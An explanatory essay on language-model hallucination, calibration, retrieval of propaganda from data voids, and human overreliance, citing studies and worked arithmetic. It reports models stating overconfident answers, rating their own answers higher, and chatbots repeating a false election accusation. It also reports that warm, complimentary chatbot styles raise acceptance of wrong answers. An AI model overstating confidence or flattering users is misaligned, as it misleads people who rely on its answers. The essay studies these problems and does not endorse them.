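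Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable, partly because they define it differently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, using a database of answers, a calculator, and the response "I don't know" to everything else. The proof, however, counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". For someone who might act on the answer, "I don't know" is much safer than an invented fact, but a model that gives that response too readily is of little use.

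### Calibration and how to measure it

A model can withhold its bad guesses only if its confidence indicates which ones are bad. Calibration is how closely stated or internal confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 70 of them, those forecasts are well calibrated.

The usual measure for models is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups each covering ten percentage points. In each group they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers:

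expected calibration error = sum of (share of answers in group × gap in group)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its answers fall into three groups.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 20 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10 |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 16 percentage points. Most of it comes from the first group, where the model is nearly certain but wrong a quarter of the time. In the last group the model is slightly underconfident, which also adds to the calibration error.

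A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence scores are useful. This model gets 69 of the 100 questions right. If it gave every answer a confidence of 69%, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell from the scores which answers to check.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

The training that turns a base model into a chatbot makes calibration worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested base and chat versions of six open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen3 4B and 30B, and Gemma 3 4B and 27B) on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They measured a model's confidence in each option by the probability it gave that option. On average, the chat versions were about 5 points more accurate, but their expected calibration error was 22 points, compared with 6 for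 the base versions.

The researchers then showed the chat versions a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They presented the same answer, word for word, sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The gap averaged 16 points when the researchers measured confidence from the model's probabilities, 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high".

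This suggests pasting a model's answer back as if the user had written it, then asking the model how likely it is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this improved calibration, but their test favoured the method. They asked about all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. In normal use, the method could make a model that is right 80% of the time underconfident.

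Stated confidence can be much further off. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B) on a hard exam with ten options per question. The models got 16% to 29% of the questions right, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Gemma did worst, with an accuracy of about 16%, which implies an average stated confidence of about 94%.

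The models' internal probabilities were more accurate than the confidence they stated. For Llama 3.2 3B, the calibration error was 8.5 points using its internal probabilities and 62.5 points using its stated confidence. The model contained usable information about its own uncertainty, but someone reading its answer would not have seen it. On easier tests, the stated confidence was often no worse than the probabilities, and sometimes better. The models were most overconfident on the questions they were least able to answer, where a warning would have been most useful.

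These figures may not apply to the strongest models. The largest model in either study has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024, and the developers of leading hosted models don't release the base versions that the first comparison requires. Karmakar and Chatterjee cite earlier research in which larger models sometimes gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty. Llama 3.1 70B was only 1.5 points more confident in its own answers when asked for a percentage. But the difference was 35 points for Qwen3 30B, larger than for the 4-billion-parameter version, so a bigger model isn't necessarily better calibrated. The results apply directly to the small models that people run on their own computers, whether for privacy or to avoid monitoring.

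### How often the leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the AI comparison firm Artificial Analysis (2025), provides the best current figures on guessing by the strongest models. At launch, the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

The firm's published "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, although it answered only 10% of all the questions incorrectly.

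Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the latest rates, which are 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are for the maximum effort setting.

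The share of all answers that are wrong also depends on accuracy. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and got 11% of the remaining 42% wrong, which is just under 5% of all questions. The October report gives Opus 5.5 an overall score of 48 but doesn't give its accuracy. The two Gemini models' scores equal the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, to within rounding. If Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5 in the same way, it got about 65% right and 17% wrong.

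| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions it tried to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (estimate) | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |

The last column matters most to someone who has just received an answer. On this test, about one in five answers from Opus 5.5 would be wrong, compared with one in 14 from Carbon. But Opus also answers more questions correctly, and Carbon declines to answer more than a third of the questions. Carbon would be safer for someone who can't check the answers, though someone who can might prefer Opus.

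A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model is good. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

Developers evidently have some control over how often their models guess. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a model that knows more can still guess more often when it doesn't know the answer.

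Kalai and colleagues wanted the main rankings of models to penalise wrong answers, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore. This has begun on a small scale. In the overall ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, avoiding hallucination counts for 5% of the score and accuracy on the same test for 10%. The rest comes from coding, science, office work and hard exam questions.

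None of these rates measures how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. The questions are difficult, and in October the firm removed those that had become too easy for the models. People ask many easier questions, and chatbots often search the web before answering.

### Data voids

When a chatbot searches the web, the model writes its answer using text from the pages the search finds. This can help it answer a question about an obscure birthday if a reliable page gives the date, but it can do harm if the only pages on a subject are false.

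A data void is a topic with so little trustworthy coverage that planted material dominates what a search finds. Somebody can create one by inventing an event. If a report falsely claims that an army has captured a town, it may be the only report on the subject, because reporters don't usually write about captures that haven't happened. Breaking news creates a temporary void, because a false claim can circulate for hours before anyone checks it. Search engines have had the same problem for years, but they show a list of pages with their sources, whereas a chatbot combines what it finds into a single answer.

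The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models with web search, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream outlets hardly cover. For each model, 128 answers concerned contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of these answers and Mistral in 71%.

The totals are similar, but the models treated the claims very differently. GDI reports the treatment as a share of the answers that repeated a claim, and the table shows these figures converted to shares of all 128 answers.

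| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. GDI says it had not. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's claim and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. Mistral answered yes in one reply without a caveat. GDI asked Mistral the question eight times, and the answers ranged from presenting the capture as fact to finding no evidence for it.

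### How common retrieved propaganda is

The 70% figure applies to data voids, which GDI sought out, so it is weak evidence about ordinary questions. It also includes answers that warned the reader. The study covers only two models, and because GDI asked at least one question repeatedly, the 128 answers may concern far fewer separate claims.

A much larger study found a lower rate. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, put them to five leading models, and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Fewer than 10% of the responses aligned with narratives the Kremlin was pushing, even when the questions were about those narratives. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the responses that gave the Kremlin's view of events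 also included doubts about it.

Greene and Shapiro think earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because they were too small, and they also object to questions selected in ways that readers can't check. Sample size can't explain the difference between their result and GDI's. With 128 independent answers, the margin of error around 70% would be about 8 points, and repeated questions would widen it, but hardly to 60 points. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. GDI's closest figures to Greene and Shapiro's are the 20% and 34% of answers that presented a claim as true. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions. Many Kremlin narratives concern events that newspapers have covered thoroughly, so a search finds plenty of reliable pages.

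Both results can therefore be right. A model may do well on nearly all questions about a war but badly on the few about an invented event in an obscure village. Those few would barely change an average over thousands of questions, but a propagandist can choose to focus on exactly those topics.

The language of the question also affects what a search finds. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* compared answers to the same questions in several languages. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and for none of the 98 matching answers in English. This doesn't prove that the models used those pages. Greene and Shapiro report that, in another project, every major commercial model answered questions about voting in the 2026 American election much worse in Spanish than in English.

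It is less clear whether propagandists are targeting the models. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes a suspected tactic called "LLM grooming", in which hostile states target data voids (subjects with little credible information) to influence chatbots' answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence for it in a small study and concluded that chatbots may refer to Kremlin-linked sites simply because credible information is missing. The user gets the same false answer either way, but if missing information is the cause, reliable reporting on the subject should help even if the propaganda stays online.

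In a GDI test, blocking a list of 191 known propaganda sites did not clearly change how often Claude agreed with false claims. Without the block, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for only one. Yet 10 of 34 answers agreed with the false claims in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample was too small to rule out an effect. The claims may also have spread to sites that weren't on the list, or the model may have accepted what the question implied.

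### The false video about James Talarico

A case from the 2026 American midterm elections shows how quickly a new falsehood can reach chatbots' answers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. It appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, and more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. Graphika and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos.

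The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several chatbots whether anyone had made such an accusation against Talarico. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results. AI Overview also cited pages that didn't mention the matter. A reader who saw the links but didn't open them would have thought the claim had support.

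The question was hard to answer well because someone had made the accusation, so a plain "no" would also have been wrong. A good answer would have said that the accusation came from an unverified video and that no reliable outlet had confirmed it. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information changes quickly and can lack essential context.

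It isn't known how many people saw the chatbots' answers or whether the answers affected any votes. Storm-1516 may not have been trying to reach the chatbots, since a video with 850,000 views had a large audience without them. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis, argues that AI companies should make their chatbots warn users when information on a subject is scarce or poorly sourced. Current models can do this, as Claude did in its answer about Volnoye, but in GDI's test they often didn't.

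## Why people trust answers more than their accuracy warrants

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader doubts it and checks further. Whether readers check depends partly on the trust gap, which is their average confidence that an answer is right minus the share of answers that are right. If readers are 80% confident on average in a set of answers and 55% of those answers are right, the trust gap is 25 percentage points.

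When people's confidence in a model's answers is much higher than the answers' accuracy, overreliance is likely, meaning that people accept the model's output when it is wrong. This can happen even when their confidence matches the accuracy on average, because they may still not know which answers to check.

### Measuring the trust gap

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o were right. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, with the model's answer and usually its explanation. The models got between 50% and 63% of the questions right.

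In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was about 29 points, mainly because they overestimated the model's accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest. The choice of questions may explain part of the error. The researchers picked them so that the model's internal confidence ranged evenly from low to high, which probably made the set harder than an ordinary exam. Someone who expected the model to perform as well as usual would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions.

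That objection is weaker against the second finding, which concerns how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Here too, readers did not get most of the useful information in the models' probabilities.

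### Length, tone and warmth

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), some with a short one (34 words), and some with only a statement of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right from wrong. People rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that people read superficially and took length as a sign of quality.

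All of these explanations were fluent, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of fluency. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) draws on earlier research to argue that users mistake a polished style for reliability, and that citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing make a model look like an expert. The readers of GPT-2's news stories who noticed errors but scored the stories on plausibility behaved similarly.

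With all three models, tone strongly affected people's confidence. It was lowest when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and highest when it began with "I am sure". Reading such phrases this way is sensible, but models often sound just as sure when they are guessing.

A friendly manner can also make people more likely to accept a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual questions with a chatbot that gave wrong answers to three of them. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, while others got a warm one that gave the same answers but added emojis, an opening compliment ("Amazing question!") and a friendly offer to continue. The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would accept a wrong answer, which would raise a 50% chance to about 67%.

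Yazan and colleagues emphasise that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth probably makes people agree more with whatever the chatbot tells them. The additions also made the warm answers longer, which may have contributed to the effect. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of them saw its cheerfulness as a reason to trust it less.

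People also check less when they feel the model has understood them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a car. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each participant then judged three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it without help, then recommend a lock that suited the answer but took two weeks to arrive.

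Participants who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also accepted more of the correct ones (76% compared with 61%), so they were more accepting in general but hardly better at telling correct recommendations from faulty ones. They reviewed each recommendation for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 for the others. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about (60%) than in a part it hadn't (43%). The questions made the recommendations fit people's preferences better, but people seem to have taken that fit as a sign that the rest was right too.

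### Whether people check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey, found that awareness that models make mistakes was high among both users and non-users. Some users said they checked a result when it looked "suspicious". This saves effort, but it works only if wrong answers look different from right ones, and participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could barely tell them apart.

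People may also overstate how carefully they check AI output. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI in daily life. During the experiment, they opened the sources for fewer than half of the recommendations. They could find the planted faults without opening the sources, by comparing the recommendation with the task, so this doesn't prove that they were careless. But they later reported noticing only 40% to 50% of those faults, even though the requirements were displayed next to the recommendation.

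People probably find it harder to catch errors that they can only find by opening a source. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, while only one identified a factual error that contradicted the source.

Yazan and colleagues recorded checking directly, with a browser extension that logged the pages people visited. Every question came with a button that opened a web search. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites for all six questions and 63 visited none, so checking was mostly a personal habit. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no measurable difference to whether people looked it up.

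People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit websites. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have lost trust because their searches contradicted the chatbot. The sample may also be unusual, since most people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

People who visited more websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues think many people took a single page that agreed with the chatbot as sufficient confirmation. But the questions were also unusually hard to look up, because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but several sources give Asian elephants. A web search would probably help more with an ordinary question.

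Checking also takes time, and people often use a model to save time. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked on a quiz, a summary and a travel plan with a model whose responses contained planted errors. People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit the text they pasted. Those who let many through often skipped the instructions, copied whole sections and kept returning to the model's response.

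Some participants hesitated over an error and asked the model about it, but accepted it anyway. Similarly, Yazan and colleagues found that people with high trust preferred to question the chatbot rather than look elsewhere. Asking the model is quick, but it is a weak check if the model repeats its mistakes.

The study by Liu and colleagues can't show that copying causes overreliance, since people who already trust the model will copy more. The researchers also encouraged reliance by setting time limits that made the model's help necessary and telling participants that they might be paid less if they didn't use it. Many office workers face similar pressure, but someone at home asking about a medicine usually doesn't.

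### Whether more accurate models make errors more dangerous

Past correct answers are another reason to trust a model, and a better one than length or warmth. But OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the risks of GPT-4, warned that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". Users notice that the model is right about things they know, so they come to trust it on things they don't. As their trust grows and mistakes become harder to spot, they challenge the model less and miss more of the errors that remain.

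The study by Yazan and colleagues gives some evidence for the first step. Frequent users of chatbots trusted them more, and one participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". But trust may also lead people to use chatbots more. Whether the chatbot's first answer was right had no clear effect on later agreement, but this is a poor test of the argument because participants often couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

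*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a model less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. People could therefore keep trusting a model that fails only on hard questions, and as models improve, a larger share of their errors is likely to be on such questions.

Whether the total number of unnoticed errors rises is a matter of arithmetic:

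uncaught errors = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its users catch 80% of its errors. Users then miss a fifth of the 20% of answers that are wrong, so 4% of all answers are uncaught errors. Now suppose a better model is right 95% of the time, but users trust it so much that they catch only 10% of its errors. Uncaught errors then make up 4.5% of all answers, slightly more than before. The table shows other cases.

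| Accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Share of errors caught | Uncaught errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 95% | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 95% | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| 95% | 50 | 10% | 45 |
| 97% | 30 | 0% | 30 |

When a model becomes more accurate, the proportion of its answers that are wrong and go unnoticed rises only if the share of errors people miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong and people miss 20% of those errors, so 4% of all answers are unnoticed errors. If the error rate then falls to 5%, people would have to miss more than 80% of errors for that proportion to rise. Once the model is more than 96% accurate, fewer than 4% of its answers are wrong, so the proportion is lower than at the start even if nobody checks anything.

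The total number of uncaught errors is most likely to rise among people who check carefully now but would stop if they had a more accurate model. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants who weren't asked any questions accepted 39% of the faulty recommendations. At that rate, 7.8% of the answers from a model with 80% accuracy would be uncaught errors. Switching to the model with 95% accuracy would reduce that to 5% at most, even if people stopped checking entirely.

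OpenAI's claim can still be true of each error. In the first example, an error by the better model is 4.5 times as likely to go unnoticed, even though the total number of unnoticed errors barely changes. People may also use a better model more often and for more serious questions. If they catch 80% of errors with either model, raising accuracy from 80% to 95% reduces uncaught errors from 40 to 10 per 1,000 answers. But someone who then asks 5,000 questions instead of 1,000 ends up with 50 uncaught errors instead of 40.

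None of the experiments described here shows that the total number of uncaught errors rises as models become more accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats the argument that accuracy breeds unwarranted trust but doesn't measure it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, which supports one step of the argument. A proper test would give groups of people models of different accuracy for several weeks and count the errors they missed. Until someone runs one, it is reasonable to believe that people check better models less, but not that more errors go uncaught overall as a result.

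### Rejecting right answers

People can also make the opposite mistake, called underreliance, and reject a correct answer. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

A large medical trial shows how much of a model's knowledge can fail to reach the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to name the conditions they considered relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was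 mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group was no worse than these users at choosing what to do, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

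Some accuracy was lost during the conversations, where the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, partly because people left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Accuracy was also lost when participants gave their answers. About half of those whose model had mentioned a relevant condition failed to include one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

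The participants, like those in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, couldn't tell the model's good suggestions from its bad ones, so the problem wasn't simply too much or too little trust. Some judged the model by its manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

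The trial took place in 2024, and newer models contain more medical knowledge and may generate better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether these improvements will help users or only widen the gap between what the model can do alone and what people achieve with it. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully.

General suspicion is not a good solution. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and were slightly less accurate overall. That chatbot was wrong half the time, so suspicion should have helped more than usual. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who rejects a fifth of its right answers loses 19 right answers in every 100 to guard against five wrong ones. If they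 look those answers up, they lose only time, but if they guess instead, they will usually be worse off.

### What reduces overreliance

A useful remedy should therefore lower trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence does this to some extent. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer. In those ratings, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

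Their own answers did not improve, because most of them didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Outside an experiment, they could have asked somebody else. The method also depends on the model having good internal estimates, and it fails if the model hedges everything. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mentions early studies suggesting that GPT-4's hedging may itself have encouraged overreliance, because users came to trust a model that sounded cautious. It adds that people may stop noticing the warnings over time.

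Showing people evidence helps them check an AI-generated answer better than showing them a model's explanation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of helping people check an answer against a document. Some participants had only the document, some also saw the relevant passages from it, and some also saw a model's explanation. Both kinds of help made people faster without making them less accurate overall. But the explanations increased trust and reliance, and people caught fewer of the AI's errors, whereas the passages reduced reliance. When answers combined information from several places, people were somewhat less accurate with either kind of help than with the document alone.

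The passages were already on the screen, which probably matters. The chatbot used by Yazan and colleagues always linked to its sources, but those links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited.

Other remedies also have drawbacks. Liu and colleagues note that designs that force people to think before accepting an answer demand more effort and can lead them to reject good advice. They suggest intervening only when a user's behaviour indicates overreliance, such as pasting a long passage without reading it. They have shown that such behaviour is associated with overreliance, but not yet that interrupting it helps.

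Comparing answers from different models can expose inconsistencies that are not visible in a single confident answer. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues most often decided what to believe by looking for agreement between sources, and those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate. But participants did no better on questions for which they consulted more of these tools than they usually did, so people who use several tools may simply be more skilled. Two models can also agree on a wrong answer because both found the same misleading web page.

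## Why guidance that is often wrong can still do harm

A model that often makes mistakes may still help someone do something difficult, because people can try again when an attempt fails. Any single attempt at a long task will probably fail, since one wrong step is enough to ruin it and people miss many of the model's mistakes. Those mistakes also hurt honest users who rely on the model.

### Ten steps and a second try

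Suppose a task has ten steps, a model's advice on each is right 90% of the time, and an error on one step doesn't change the chance of an error on another. Someone who follows the advice perfectly will then get all ten steps right in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰).

How much a retry helps depends on when the person notices a failure. A baker can see that dough hasn't risen before baking it, but may not discover that the recipe had too much salt until they taste the loaf. If every failure is immediately obvious and the person can try each step three times, they fail a step only when the advice is wrong three times in a row, which happens once in a thousand cases. The chance of completing all ten steps is then 0.999¹⁰, or 99%.

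If failure shows only at the end, the person has to repeat the whole task without knowing which step was wrong. Five full attempts still give an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.65⁵). Someone who has to start over after each failure needs about 29 steps on average to finish, compared with about 11 for someone who sees each failure as it happens.

People also make mistakes of their own. If a beginner carries out a correctly advised step successfully only 80% of the time, each step succeeds 72% of the time, and a single attempt at the whole task succeeds less than 4% of the time. If the beginner can tell right away when a step has failed and can try each step up to three times, the chance of completing the task still rises to 80%. If failures only become clear at the end, five full attempts raise it only to 17%.

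A model that makes mistakes may also be more reliable than the user's other sources. Someone who used only the internet and got each step right 80% of the time would complete all ten steps in 11% of attempts. A model that is wrong on one step in ten would roughly triple their chances, assuming they followed it without making mistakes of their own.

### When the model repeats its mistake

Asking a model again may correct a random error, but if the model learned something false in training, it may give the same wrong answer every time.

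Suppose half of the model's errors are persistent, so that each step has a 5% chance of advice that stays wrong however often the person asks. The chance that all ten steps avoid such an error is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and retrying cannot raise the success rate above that. In both columns of the table, the advice is right 90% of the time on a first request.

| How the person tries | All errors independent | Half of the errors persistent |
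|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 35% | 35% |
| Five full attempts, with failure showing only at the end | 88% | 59% |
| Three tries per step, with each failure showing at once | 99% | 60% |

Two models can get the same score on a test that asks each question once, even though one is far more useful to someone who keeps asking. Testers would have to repeat the questions to find the difference.

The 60% ceiling applies to someone who relies on one model. A second model with its own persistent errors on 5% of steps would raise the ceiling to 98% if the two models' errors were unrelated, or to 78% if half of them were the same. The person would still need a way to tell which model was right.

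The laboratory evidence looks most like the case in which errors persist. Novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues could repeat each task as often as they liked, yet Rodriguez and colleagues found that about half of those who used models for the DNA task still had an unworkable plan in their last attempt.

The models did seem to help with growing cells. That task was closer to the case where failures show early, because a novice can notice that cells are dying and start again. The comparison with the ten-step example is loose, since some participants gave up early and not every bad plan was caused by the model.

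### Many attempts and severe outcomes

Even if each person will almost certainly fail, somebody may succeed if enough people try. If N people each have a chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If 1,000 people each attempt an attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A model that doubled each person's chance would raise this to 86%. If only ten people tried, the same model would raise it from 1% to 2%. The number of people who attempt a particular kind of attack therefore matters as much as how much the model improves each person's chance, and that number is usually unknown.

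The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, which is doubtful if everyone asks the same model. Shared errors make it less likely that anyone succeeds, but more likely that several people do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model's method can't work for anybody, and a 1-in-500 chance for each person if it can. Each person's overall chance is still one in a thousand, but the chance of at least one success among 1,000 people falls from 63% to 43%. The average number of successes is still one, so if the method works, two people succeed on average.

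Likelihood is only part of the risk, because a rare success can do more damage than many common ones:

expected damage = number of attempts × chance of success × damage if it succeeds

A thousand attempts at fraud that each have a 50% chance of costing a victim $1,000 do $500,000 of damage on average. A single attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 billion of damage does $1 million on average, although it will almost certainly fail. Even this comparison understates the danger of the large attempt, because people can learn from a series of small frauds and protect themselves, while a disaster may do all its damage before anyone can react.

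Unreliable output does give some protection against the most destructive projects, because they tend to need the most steps and errors add up over a long task. If a task has 50 steps and each is done with 90% accuracy, a single attempt succeeds in 0.5% of cases. But if the person notices each failure immediately and can try each step three times, the figure rises to 95%, so the length of a task protects people mainly when its failures are hard to see. Task length offers no protection against disinformation, which takes few steps and needs little accuracy.

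### Why an honest user can't rely on errors

In the first example, an attacker who needs ten correct answers fails in 65% of single attempts. An honest person who asks the same model ten unrelated health questions has the same 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A single wrong answer can be enough to hurt that person, though most do no harm.

Suppose a model confuses two substances with similar names, one poisonous and the other safe. Someone who wants the poison may end up with the safe substance, so their plan fails, but someone who wants the safe substance may end up with the poison. Unless the model can tell these two people apart, any improvement that corrects the mistake for one will also correct it for the other.

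An attacker whose device doesn't work can go back and ask why, as the rocket builders in Yemen did. A patient may learn of the mistake by falling ill, and the retries in the calculations above don't help much once someone has taken the wrong dose. Zhang and colleagues, who studied novices on biology problems, mention the related danger that a model can help well-meaning people who aren't careful enough begin work they don't know how to do safely.

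### The man who replaced his salt

The best-documented injury is a case of bromism, or bromide poisoning, described in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025). A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, about 230 times the upper limit of the normal range.

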